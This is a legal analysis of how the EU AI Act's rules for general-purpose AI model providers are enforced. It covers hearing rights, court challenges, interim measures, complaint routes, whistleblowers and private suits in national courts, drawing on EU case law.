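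A provider that needs more than the 21 days to answer preliminary findings can request an extension, with reasons, before the deadline passes. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks because that is the minimum in competition law. The 50-page limit is probably less of a handicap than the deadline. At the permitted 4,700 characters per page, a provider can submit 235,000 characters, or roughly 39,000 words, plus annexes with evidence.

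Competition law also gives companies an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, and BSA wanted both. In a dispute over whether a risk assessment was good enough, questioning the engineers for an hour might well be more useful than reading another 20 pages. Omitting an oral hearing is unlikely to be unlawful, though, because the right to be heard in EU law does not generally include a right to be heard in person.

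Access to the Commission's file is more complicated. If the Commission builds part of its case on documents from a rival provider, its procedural regulation entitles the accused company to every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. The company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file without redactions, sometimes only at the Commission's offices. The company must name these people in advance, and they cannot be its employees or tell it what they read.

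This protects the rival, but it also stops the people who can read the evidence from discussing it with the engineers who built the model. They have one week to ask for a version that the company can see, which the Commission will grant only in exceptional cases where it is indispensable for the defence. If they go to work for the company or another firm in the same markets within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. Nobody on the company's side has a right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

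CCIA Europe was more concerned about the rival's position. When a company gives the Commission trade secrets, the Commission may not accept that they are secret, or may think there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has one week to object. CCIA Europe wanted extensions where many documents are in dispute, but the regulation sets this deadline itself and allows extensions only of deadlines that the Commission sets. If the company objects, the Commission can still order disclosure by a reasoned decision, but the decision cannot take effect for at least another week, which gives the company just enough time to ask a court to stop it.

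### Which acts a provider can challenge

By early December 2026, no provider was known to have brought a case under the Act's rules on models. The general rules on challenging EU acts apply. The closest precedents come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the Commission also supervises large technology companies directly.

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. A company can challenge a decision addressed to it. Anyone else must normally show that the decision concerns them "directly and individually", which is much harder.

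A provider has two months from notification to sue, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If it receives a decision on 1 March 2027, it must sue by 11 May. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice within a similar period, but only on points of law.

In *IBM v Commission* (60/81), decided in 1981, the Court of Justice held that a company can challenge only measures whose binding effects distinctly change its legal position. IBM had tried to stop a competition case by challenging the Commission's decision to open it and its statement of objections, the equivalent of preliminary findings. The Court refused to hear the action because these were preparatory steps. A company can raise any flaws in such steps when it challenges the final decision.

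Applied to the AI Act, the test gives roughly the following results.

| Step | Can the provider challenge it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a dialogue | No | Creates no obligation |
| Request for information (Art. 91) | Disputed | Depends on whether the provider has to answer |
| Decision requesting access to a model (Art. 92) | Yes | Binding, with a fine for refusal |
| Request to fix, restrict or withdraw a model (Art. 93) | Probably | Called a request, but ignoring it can lead to a fine |
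| Interim measures | Yes | Binding and immediate |
| Opening of proceedings, preliminary findings | No | Preparatory, as in *IBM* |
| Decision to disclose a company's secrets | Yes | The harm occurs before any final decision |
| Designation as a model with systemic risk (Art. 52) | Yes | Brings extra duties |
| Fine (Art. 101) | Yes | Final decision, with full review |

The Commission must request access by a decision, so a provider can technically contest the terms of access before having to comply, although AI & Partners had complained, according to PPC Land, that it could not. In practice, the provider will have to comply while the case continues, unless the court suspends the decision.

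### Can a provider challenge a "simple request for information"?

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". In competition law, a simple request is one that a company may ignore, although it risks a fine if it answers with false information. A request by decision is compulsory, and the company can challenge it. In 2016, for example, the Court of Justice annulled a decision demanding information from HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely (C-247/14 P).

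The amended AI Act makes the same distinction for AI systems. Under Article 75a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a simple request must state that there is no obligation to reply. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. A provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

The August requests may be voluntary, as their title suggests, in which case a provider cannot challenge them, but the Commission should not be able to fine it for not replying either. Or they may be ordinary requests under Article 91 with a misleading title. Since *IBM*, the courts have looked at what an act does rather than what it is called, and an order to hand over documents under threat of a fine changes a company's legal position. The statement of objections in *IBM*, by contrast, did not require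 the company to do anything.

In *État luxembourgeois v B* (C-245/19 and C-246/19), the Court of Justice held in 2020 that a company ordered by a national tax authority to disclose information it holds must be able to challenge the order directly, without first breaking it and risking a penalty. The Court thereby rejected an argument similar to one the Commission could make, that a provider can always refuse and then contest the fine. The Court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds the Commission.

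The second reading seems better, because Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests, but it creates a risk for providers. If the August requests were open to challenge, a provider that received one on 24 August had until 3 November to challenge it. In a later case about a fine, the Commission could argue that the provider had missed this deadline and could no longer contest the request. The Commission could avoid the problem by stating in each request whether the provider has to answer.

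### Suspension and the review of fines

An action in the General Court does not stop a decision from taking effect. The provider must apply separately to the court's President for a suspension. It must present a plausible case and show that it would suffer serious and irreparable damage before the judgment. The President then weighs the provider's interests against the public interest. Losing money is rarely enough, because a company can usually recover it later. A provider would have a better argument if the decision forced it to reveal its model's weights or withdraw its main model.

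Providers can take some encouragement from Facebook's dispute with the Commission over a demand for internal documents in a competition case (T-451/20 R). In October 2020 the President of the General Court suspended part of the demand until the two sides had a secure procedure for examining documents with sensitive personal data. A provider could ask for a similar arrangement for its model weights.

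Amazon's experience under the DSA is less encouraging. In 2023 it won a suspension of its duty to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site, which it said would reveal confidential information. In March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension (C-639/23 P(R)). The Vice-President accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable damage, but gave more weight to the EU's interest in the law taking effect without years of delay. The Commission would make the same argument about a model it considered dangerous.

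The court reviews fines more fully than other decisions. Normally it can annul a decision but not rewrite it, and on complex technical questions it mostly looks for obvious errors. Under Article 101(5), it has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission fined a provider €300 million for a three-year breach and the judges found that the breach had lasted only one year, they could set a new amount themselves. A provider that challenges a fine therefore risks a higher one. Decisions that don't set a fine, such as an order for access, get only the ordinary review.

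The first fine under the DSA suggests how such a case might look. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and on 16 February 2026 Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings each brought an action before the General Court, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reported. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), xAI Holdings asks the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, to annul it as far as it concerns xAI Holdings, or to annul all or part of the fine. A model provider that belongs to a larger group would probably make the same three requests.

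### Are interim measures lawful?

CCIA Europe argues that the interim measures in the procedural regulation exceed the Commission's powers, because the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow such measures only for AI systems. It also warns that withdrawing a model could disable many products built on it, and might not work for an open-source model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

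It is probably too late to challenge the procedural regulation directly, because the Commission published it on 21 July 2026 and the time limit ran out in mid-October. But a provider that receives an order under the regulation can challenge the order and, in the same case, argue under Article 277 of the Treaty that the rule it is based on is unlawful (a "plea of illegality"). Apple's dispute over its designation under the Digital Markets Act, which the General Court (2026) decided on 8 July, also involved such a plea.

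The procedural regulation is an implementing act, which the Commission adopts to put a law into practice. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13), decided in 2014, the Court of Justice held that such an act may add detail but may not supplement or amend the law, even on minor points. The AI Act authorises the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to keep a model off the market is not part of an evaluation, and the regulation allows it only before proceedings open, so it is hard to fit under either heading. The DSA and the Digital Markets Act both grant this power expressly, which suggests that the legislators would have done the same in the AI Act if they had intended the Commission to have it.

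The Commission has good replies. Article 93 already allows it to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 94 allows for measures too urgent for a prior hearing. The procedural regulation's wording on urgency closely resembles that of the Market Surveillance Regulation, to which Article 94 refers. The Commission could therefore say that it has only described how it will use an existing power in an emergency. Uuk also supports interim measures, because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through the products built on it.

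Second, in *Camera Care v Commission* (792/79 R, 1980), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that a Commission decision ending an infringement might otherwise come too late to be of use. It required the measures to be temporary, to do no more than preserve the existing situation, and to respect the company's essential procedural rights.

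On balance, the providers' plea is serious. *Camera Care* helps the Commission only if Article 93 gives it a power to order a withdrawal, but Article 93 refers to requests. For an urgent withdrawal, the Commission's safest course would be to use Article 93 itself and hear the provider promptly afterwards, rather than rely on a rule it wrote for itself.

The nearest precedent concerns the supervisory fees that large platforms pay under the DSA. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission's decision setting TikTok's supervisory fee* (2025) explains that the Commission had unlawfully used an implementing act to set the method of calculation. The General Court is therefore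 willing to annul a decision because the Commission chose the wrong legal instrument.

The platforms gained little from winning. The judges found no error in the duty to pay, and they kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct its method (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025). They did not decide the platforms' main complaint, about how the Commission counted their users (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025). Disputes over the fees have continued. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat under Digital Services Act* (2026) records a new case in February 2026.

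A successful plea against interim measures would have more lasting consequences than one against the fees. The Commission could fix the fees with a delegated act, a different type of instrument that can supplement a law. But the AI Act does not allow delegated acts on enforcement against model providers, so only the European Parliament and the member states could add the missing power to impose interim measures.

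### Disputes over systemic-risk status

A provider can challenge its model's status as a model with systemic risk in court only after the Commission has made a decision. Above the 10^25 threshold, the status follows from the Act itself, so the provider can go to court only once the Commission has rejected its argument that the model is an exception. If the Commission designated the model by decision, the provider can challenge that decision.

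The provider should not let the two months pass and rely on asking for a reassessment later. It would need new reasons to request one, and the EU courts do not normally hear a challenge to a decision that merely confirms an earlier one.

The online fashion retailer Zalando brought the closest comparable case. The Commission designated it as a very large online platform in April 2023 because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). The designation brought extra duties, much as systemic-risk status does under the AI Act. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other companies, and the DSA's platform rules cover only the second activity. Zalando argued that customers who bought only from Zalando should not count towards the threshold, as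 Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains.

The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. Zalando could not separate the two groups of customers, so the Commission could count all 83 million, according to Heise's *Classification as VLOP*. The court also rejected the argument that the rules were disproportionate and too uncertain, according to Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*.

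Providers themselves hold the figures on the computation used in training, so a provider that can't show which computation went into which model may find that the Commission counts all of it. Challenging the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary would probably fail, especially since the AI Act lets providers argue that their model is an exception. Providers would have a better chance of success if they showed that the Commission miscounted, ignored relevant benchmark results or failed to give proper reasons.

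Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* (2025). Brandstätter (2025), in *Zalando to argue EU court used 'flawed definition' in DSA ruling*, expected the company to contest the method of counting users and the burden of proof. A ruling that the Commission must itself prove the number of users would also help model providers who dispute a calculation of training compute.

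Such a victory might still come too late to be useful. Zalando waited more than two years and four months from its designation to the first judgment. After a similar wait, a model provider would probably have replaced the model, and without a suspension it would have had to meet the extra duties the whole time.

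## The view that outsiders should be able to set enforcement going

Providers can go to court if the European Commission enforces the Act too aggressively, but many people outside the companies worry that it will do too little, especially about providers that have signed the code of practice. The Future of Life Institute, which makes this case in the most detail, points out that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories "increased trust" and say that enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the code. The institute argues that if the Commission looks less closely at these companies, others who notice a breach need a way to report it to the Commission.

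People outside the Commission are also likely to hold much of the evidence. Companies that build on a model receive technical information about it and see how it behaves in their products. National authorities see which of those products go wrong, and the provider's own staff know whether the safety tests took place. The AI Office is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July.

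The case against giving outsiders too much influence is reasonable. Companies can use complaints to burden a rival, and an office of that size could spend its time on letters about missing paperwork instead of examining a more dangerous model. As a compromise, the legislators let several groups ask for enforcement but gave hardly anyone the power to require it.

| Route | Who can use it | What it must contain | What the Commission must do next |
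|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a model provider (Art. 89(2)) | Downstream providers | Contact point of the model provider, facts, rules concerned, reasons | No deadline or duty to act in the Act |
| Qualified alert (Art. 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Contact point of the model provider, facts, reasons | Decide within two weeks whether to use its powers |
| Request to use the powers over models (Art. 88(2)) | National market surveillance authorities | Why this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks | Nothing specified |
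| Request for information about a model (Art. 75(3)) | National authorities investigating a high-risk AI system | Reasons, after the authority has tried to get the information itself | Supply what it considers relevant within 30 days |
| Request to act on an AI system that the AI Office supervises (Art. 75(2a)) | National authorities | Company's name, facts, rules concerned, reasons for suspicion | Take "utmost account" of it and answer within four months |
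| Whistleblower report (Art. 87) | People with a professional link to the provider | No fixed content | No deadline in the Act |
| Complaint about an AI system (Art. 85) | Anyone | Country and a detailed description, if sent to the AI Office | Take it into account |

### Complaints from downstream providers

The Commission published a channel for these complaints two days before its enforcement powers began. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company fills in a form, signs it and emails it in any official EU language. It must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission encourages supporting documents but does not require them.

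A newspaper qualifies if it offers readers its own chatbot built on someone else's model, but not just because it suspects a provider of training on its articles. A law firm that only uses a chatbot doesn't qualify either.

Article 89(2) does not require the complaint to concern the complainant's own supplier. A company that builds on a Mistral model could apparently complain about OpenAI. A campaign group could perhaps even qualify by publishing a simple app, since a free system can also count. The Commission might object that the app existed only to make the complaint possible, but the Act contains no test of motive.

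The channel is slightly narrower than the right in the Act. Article 89(2) covers infringements "of this Regulation", but the Commission's page mentions only Articles 53 to 55, which leaves out the duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. A company that suspects a provider of hiding such a model can probably complain instead that the provider has not met the extra duties in Article 55, which apply to the same models.

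After sending the form, the complainant receives a reference number. The European Commission promises to examine the information and to tell the complainant if the complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit. It doesn't promise to answer by a particular date, or to explain a decision to take no action.

A more serious deterrent is that complainants must give their names. PPC Land, which examined the channel's privacy statement, reports that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file, and that the company complained about can get access to the file to defend itself. A start-up that depends on one supplier's model would have to consider how that supplier might react.

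The procedural regulation limits this access. The supplier can see the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, so it may never see a complaint that doesn't lead to such findings. Even after the findings are sent, only the supplier's outside lawyers and experts can see the whole file. The complainant could argue that its identity is confidential, but under Article 9(2) anyone who voluntarily supplies documents accepts that the Commission may disclose them under these rules.

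In practice, the model provider might guess much earlier who complained. If a customer asks for information on a model's limits, receives no proper answer, and the AI Office asks about the same gap a month later, the provider may have few customers to suspect. The Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from preventing their business customers from raising problems with public authorities. The AI Act has no similar rule for model providers, and it doesn't forbid them from cutting off a customer that complains. Several downstream providers could reduce the risk by complaining together, or a company could complain about a model provider it doesn't depend on.

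### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel does not depend on model providers for business, and its members are barred from having contracts with them that could affect their independence. It can issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. It could issue an alert about a model that helps people attack power grids, but it could hardly issue one because a provider lacks a copyright policy.

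*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires a simple majority of the members for an alert, or 31 votes out of 60. Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. The panel's rules must also provide for a "silence procedure", which normally means that a proposal passes unless members object, so 31 votes may be easier to reach than it sounds.

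The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. It then either uses its powers over models or closes the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it, so the process could take longer than two weeks. Before it acts, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, and three panel members advise on the measures.

The panel can't force an investigation. *Recital 163* states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the European Commission "may" use its powers. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot turn a discretion into a duty. The Commission also set no requirement to explain why it has closed an alert, although the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request to obtain documents from a provider. Such a request needs the support of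 only a third of the panel's members, or 20 people.

Even so, the Commission would find an alert hard to ignore. It chose these experts itself, and it would have to explain to the AI Board, and probably to the European Parliament, why it had dismissed a warning from most of them. It is therefore likely to take an alert more seriously than a complaint from a single company.

Other outsiders can try to persuade the panel, which can hold hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence for an alert. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. A civil society group with good evidence about a dangerous model may therefore do better to approach panel members than to write to the AI Office.

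The panel is already looking at such risks. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. There is no public record that the meeting led to an alert.

### Requests from national authorities

A national authority's options depend on whether the suspected fault is in a model or an AI system. For models, Article 88(2) allows the authority to ask the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures, but only if the authority needs this for its own tasks. The article does not require the Commission to answer and sets no deadline for an answer.

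Article 75(3) is stronger but covers less. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the model, it can have the AI Office obtain that information. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The Omnibus left this paragraph unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so national authorities will have few chances to use Article 75(3) before December 2027.

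The Omnibus added the most detailed procedure in Article 75(2a). It covers AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. To use it, a national authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. Within four months, the AI Office must tell the country's single contact point whether it intends to act and, if not, why. If it acts, it must also report major developments and the outcome.

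An authority with weaker evidence may still request an assessment from the AI Office under Article 75a(2), which the European Parliament and Council added in the same law. The authority needs only "reason to suspect" non-compliance, and the provision doesn't list what a request must contain or set a deadline for an answer. Because the two provisions overlap, the AI Office could treat a poorly supported request as one made under Article 75a(2) to avoid the four-month limit in Article 75(2a). An authority that wants an answer should therefore cite Article 75(2a) and include everything it lists.

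Some countries may have trouble using even that procedure, because the request has to go through the single contact point, and most countries were still missing from the Commission's list in March 2026.

The four-month duty does not apply to requests about models. The Irish authority can expect a reasoned answer if it suspects that a provider's chatbot manipulates users, but not if it suspects that the provider never tested the underlying model properly. If the authority described the problem as a fault in the chatbot, the AI Office would have to answer, but it would examine the chatbot under the rules for systems and could choose not to examine the model's risk assessment.

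### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a provider fabricated its safety tests even when no customer or national authority could find out. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider, or to the provider of a system that the AI Office supervises. They can attach documents, and the AI Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

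The Commission launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, and it is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive started to cover breaches of the AI Act under Article 87 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025).

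The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, even if it turns out to be wrong. It also covers people who report anonymously and are later identified, and it treats a report to an EU institution like a report to a national authority. But it works through the laws of the member states, so an engineer in Paris could use French law to challenge a dismissal, while an engineer in San Francisco would probably get little help from it. Many of the people who know most about the largest models work in California.

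Anonymity may therefore matter more to them than legal protection, but it can fail if a document reveals who had access to it. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the European Commission about the company's anti-competitive practices. The Commission later gave Roche documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested and prosecuted him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses (145/83). The Commission now has written procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities, but a provider is still likely to try to trace any internal document that appears in the case.

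A whistleblower has no right to make the Commission open a case. The directive requires national authorities to report back within three months, or six in justified cases, but it is addressed to the member states, not the Commission.

### Can anyone complain through a national authority?

Under the most ambitious argument for this view, anyone could set enforcement going. Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect "an infringement of the provisions of this Regulation" to complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority", which must take the complaint into account. The Future of Life Institute notes that the article does not limit complaints to AI systems, and that the "relevant" authority could mean the one in the complainant's own country. That authority could then ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its powers over the model. The institute thinks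 this combination could be a powerful tool for individuals, but acknowledges that nobody has yet confirmed this reading in practice.

The Act's wording gives this view some support. Article 85 does not require complainants to show personal harm, which makes it much broader than Article 89(2). Recital 170 confirms that "any natural or legal person" may complain about an infringement of the Act, although its opening sentence is about people affected by AI systems.

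The rest of the Act suggests that Article 85 does not let everyone complain about models. If it did, the legislators would have had little reason to give downstream providers a separate right to do so. The Omnibus mentions Article 85 complaints as a reason for the AI Office to use its powers over systems, but does not add them to the articles on models. And a national authority may ask the Commission to act only where this helps with the authority's own tasks, which don't include supervising model providers.

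The AI Office's complaint form reflects the narrower reading. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the form accepts complaints only about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence and excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. This doesn't settle the question, because the form doesn't govern complaints to national authorities. But it shows how the Commission reads Article 85, and any request from a national authority would go to the Commission.

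The argument works better if the complaint begins with a product. For example, a consumer association in Spain might complain that a companion chatbot, which a local start-up built on another company's model, manipulates vulnerable users in a way that the Act prohibits. If the Spanish authority finds during its investigation that the model's supplier never told the start-up about a known weakness, it has a good reason to ask the Commission to obtain the supplier's documents, because the authority needs them for its own case.

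If the same association complains that an American provider has published no training summary, the authority has no AI system to investigate. It could forward the letter to the AI Office, which could open an inquiry on its own initiative, but the Office could do the same after reading a newspaper report.

If the company that trained the model also provides the suspect chatbot, the complainant can go straight to the AI Office. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists consumers, companies and public interest organisations among those who can use the complaint form. The complaint must concern the chatbot, but the AI Office is also responsible for the model and can consider what it learns from the complaint. The Office can pass a complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

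Even if the institute's reading is right, "powerful tool" is probably too strong, because the national authority can decide not to ask and the Commission can decide not to act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that the rights in the AI Act are limited compared with those in laws such as the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a person can go to court if the data protection authority does not deal with a complaint or report on its progress within three months. Article 85 of the AI Act gives no such right, so a complainant whose national authority does nothing must rely on that country's general administrative law.

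### Can a complainant make the Commission act?

By early December 2026 there was no public record of a complaint by a downstream provider, or of a national authority's request about a model. Some may have gone unreported, because the Commission treats complaints as confidential and publishes no register of them. The known requests for information seem to have had another origin. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office sent them after it judged that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed about two publicised incidents were insufficient. No court has therefore had to decide what happens when the Commission receives a complaint and does nothing.

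In competition law, a complainant whose complaint the Commission rejects can challenge the rejection in court. Automec, an Italian car dealer, complained to the Commission after BMW refused to renew its contract. The Commission rejected the complaint because the Italian courts could deal with the matter, and Automec sued. In 1992 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, held that the Commission can set priorities and does not have to investigate every complaint (T-24/90). But it must carefully consider the facts and legal arguments a complainant presents, and give reasons that a court can check. Automec lost because the Commission had met both requirements.

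The Austrian mobile operator max.mobil complained to the Commission that Austria was favouring a competitor, and the Commission replied by letter that it would not pursue part of the complaint. In 2005 the Court of Justice held that max.mobil could not challenge the letter, because the letter had no binding legal effects (C-141/02 P). The Commission had wide discretion in using this power over member states, and the rules that give complainants rights in ordinary competition cases did not apply.

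A downstream provider's position is somewhere between the two. Like Automec, it complains about a company, and the Act expressly gives it a "right" to do so. The Digital Markets Act lets third parties inform the Commission of breaches but adds that the Commission has no obligation to follow up. The AI Act has no such disclaimer, but it also lacks the rule that mattered most in competition law, under which the Commission must explain why it intends to reject a complaint, let the complainant respond, and then adopt a decision if the complainant still disagrees.

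The answer may therefore depend on how far the case has gone. The table gives the likely result for a downstream provider.

| What the Commission does | Could the complainant challenge it? |
|---|---|
| Takes no action and writes to say so | Probably not, as in *max.mobil* |
| Rejects the complaint because the company is not a downstream provider | Perhaps, since this denies it a right in the Act |
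| Opens proceedings on the complaint, then closes them by decision | Probably |

The last result rests on the complainant's right, under Article 6(1) of the procedural regulation, to comment before the Commission closes such proceedings. The EU courts have often allowed companies with such procedural rights to challenge the final decision, as in *Metro v Commission* (26/76), a competition case from 1977. If the Commission did not ask for the complainant's views, or closed the case without addressing a central piece of its evidence, the complainant would have a good argument.

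But the right to comment is limited. It does not apply if the Commission looks into a complaint and never opens proceedings, which is how most weak complaints, and perhaps some strong ones, will end. The Commission could also say that it opened proceedings on its own initiative after its own monitoring, not because of the complaint. The complainant also has no right to see the file. In competition cases, complainants normally receive a version of the Commission's objections with business secrets removed. The Commission's procedural regulation gives downstream providers no equivalent right, so a complainant may have to argue against closure without knowing how the supplier answered its allegations.

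A complainant that hears nothing can consider an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. It must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission receives that request on 15 September 2027, it has until 15 November to define its position. If it doesn't, the complainant has until 25 January 2028 to sue, which includes the ten extra days allowed for distance.

An action for failure to act is more likely to get the complainant an answer than an investigation. Any clear reply from the Commission, even a refusal, normally ends the failure to act, and the complainant must then find a way to challenge the refusal. The complainant must also show that the Commission failed to adopt an act that would be addressed to the complainant or would concern it directly and individually. A Commission request for OpenAI's documents would be addressed to OpenAI, not to the start-up that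 complained. The courts also do not treat inaction as unlawful where the Commission is free to decide whether to act. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (247/87), decided in 1989, a banana trader could not make the Commission bring proceedings against France, because the Commission had no duty to do so.

Governments are in a stronger position because a member state can bring an action for failure to act without showing that the matter affects it individually. If the AI Office missed the four-month deadline for answering a national authority's request about a chatbot, that country's government could ask the General Court to declare the failure to answer unlawful. No such deadline applies to a request about a model, so a government would have to argue that the Commission's general duty to cooperate with member states required an answer.

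For anyone who isn't a downstream provider, the European Ombudsman is probably more useful than the EU courts. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, such as unexplained delay, refusal to answer or failure to follow their own rules. Any EU citizen can complain, as can any person living in the EU or any organisation with its registered office there. They do not need a lawyer or a challengeable decision, but they must contact the Commission first and complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts. A complaint does not suspend the deadlines for going to court, which are shorter, so a downstream provider that may also want to sue must still meet them.

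The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to investigate a provider, and the Commission can reject a recommendation. But an inquiry can change how the Commission works. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained that the Commission was not properly monitoring how Ireland applied the GDPR to large technology companies. After the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission agreed in early 2023 to collect information from national authorities every two months on their large cross-border investigations. The Ombudsman could similarly press the Commission to disclose how many complaints about model providers it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how many lead to a formal request.

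## The view that national courts can enforce the duties too

Downstream providers and campaign groups can ask the Commission to act, but they can rarely force it to. A civil court, by contrast, must decide any admissible claim, whatever the Commission's priorities are. Some legal scholars therefore argue that competitors, consumer associations and authors can sue model providers in national courts for breaching Chapter V. Opponents reply that national courts cannot enforce the chapter, because Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" it.

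The Act contains no right to sue a model provider. A claimant therefore has to rely on national law, such as a ban on unfair competition, and argue that breaking the Act also breaks that law. EU law might forbid such a claim, leave the matter to each member state, or oblige every member state to allow it. The Court of Justice has chosen between these options for other EU laws, and five of its judgments are especially relevant.

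### Five judgments on other laws

In *Muñoz* (C-253/00), decided in 2002, a Spanish company sued a competitor in England for selling grapes under the wrong variety names. The public inspectorate there had taken no action. An EU regulation required sellers to label grapes with the correct variety, but it provided for inspections and did not mention private lawsuits. The Court nevertheless held that a trader must be able to enforce the labelling duty against a competitor in civil proceedings, because such cases supplement the authorities' work and discourage breaches that are often hard to detect.

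In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for processing customers' health data without their consent. The GDPR sets out in detail what people can do if a company misuses their data, but it gives competitors no rights. The Court of Justice held that member states may still let competitors sue.

In *Meta v vzbv* (C-319/20, 2022), the federation of German consumer organisations sued Facebook's operator, without a mandate from any user, over the data that free games on the platform collected. The Court allowed the action, but it could rely on Article 80(2) of the GDPR, which expressly lets member states authorise associations to bring such actions.

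The other two judgments concern product rules, which the AI Act resembles more closely. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), a woman with defective breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court held that a law meant to protect patients does not automatically give them a claim against a certifier that neglects its duties. It left the certifier's liability to national law. In *Mercedes-Benz* (C-100/21, 2023), the buyer of a diesel car with unlawful emissions software sued the manufacturer. The Court held that the rules protected individual buyers and that member states had to give them a right to compensation. Each car comes with a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the car meets EU rules, and the Court saw this as a direct link between manufacturer and buyer.

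Bauermeister and Schwamberger (2025) write in the preface to the essay collection *Private Enforcement im Digitalen Binnenmarkt* that the contrast between these two judgments has caused uncertainty. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Schmitt sued a certifier while the car buyer sued the manufacturer, and a model provider is more like a manufacturer. *Schmitt* also left national courts free to hold that the rules on certifiers protect patients, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did under German law in 2020.

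A claimant can therefore often rely on a suitable claim that national law already offers, and needs to show only that EU law does not forbid it, not that EU law requires it. *Muñoz* and *Mercedes-Benz* matter most in countries whose law offers no such claim.

### What "exclusive" excludes

None of the laws in these five cases gave the Commission exclusive powers, so the judgments do not settle what Article 88 means. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a two-part article from February 2025, applies several of the judgments to the AI Act and concludes that private claimants can enforce two of the model providers' duties in Germany. But it does not address Article 88, which is the providers' best defence.

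The argument for excluding national courts starts from the wording of Article 88, which refers to enforcement in general, not enforcement by public authorities. If the purpose was to give providers one reading of the law, it makes little sense to stop the authorities of 27 countries from enforcing Chapter V but let their courts do it. Courts also have no model evaluators, and an order from one national court could disrupt a solution that the AI Office was negotiating for the whole EU.

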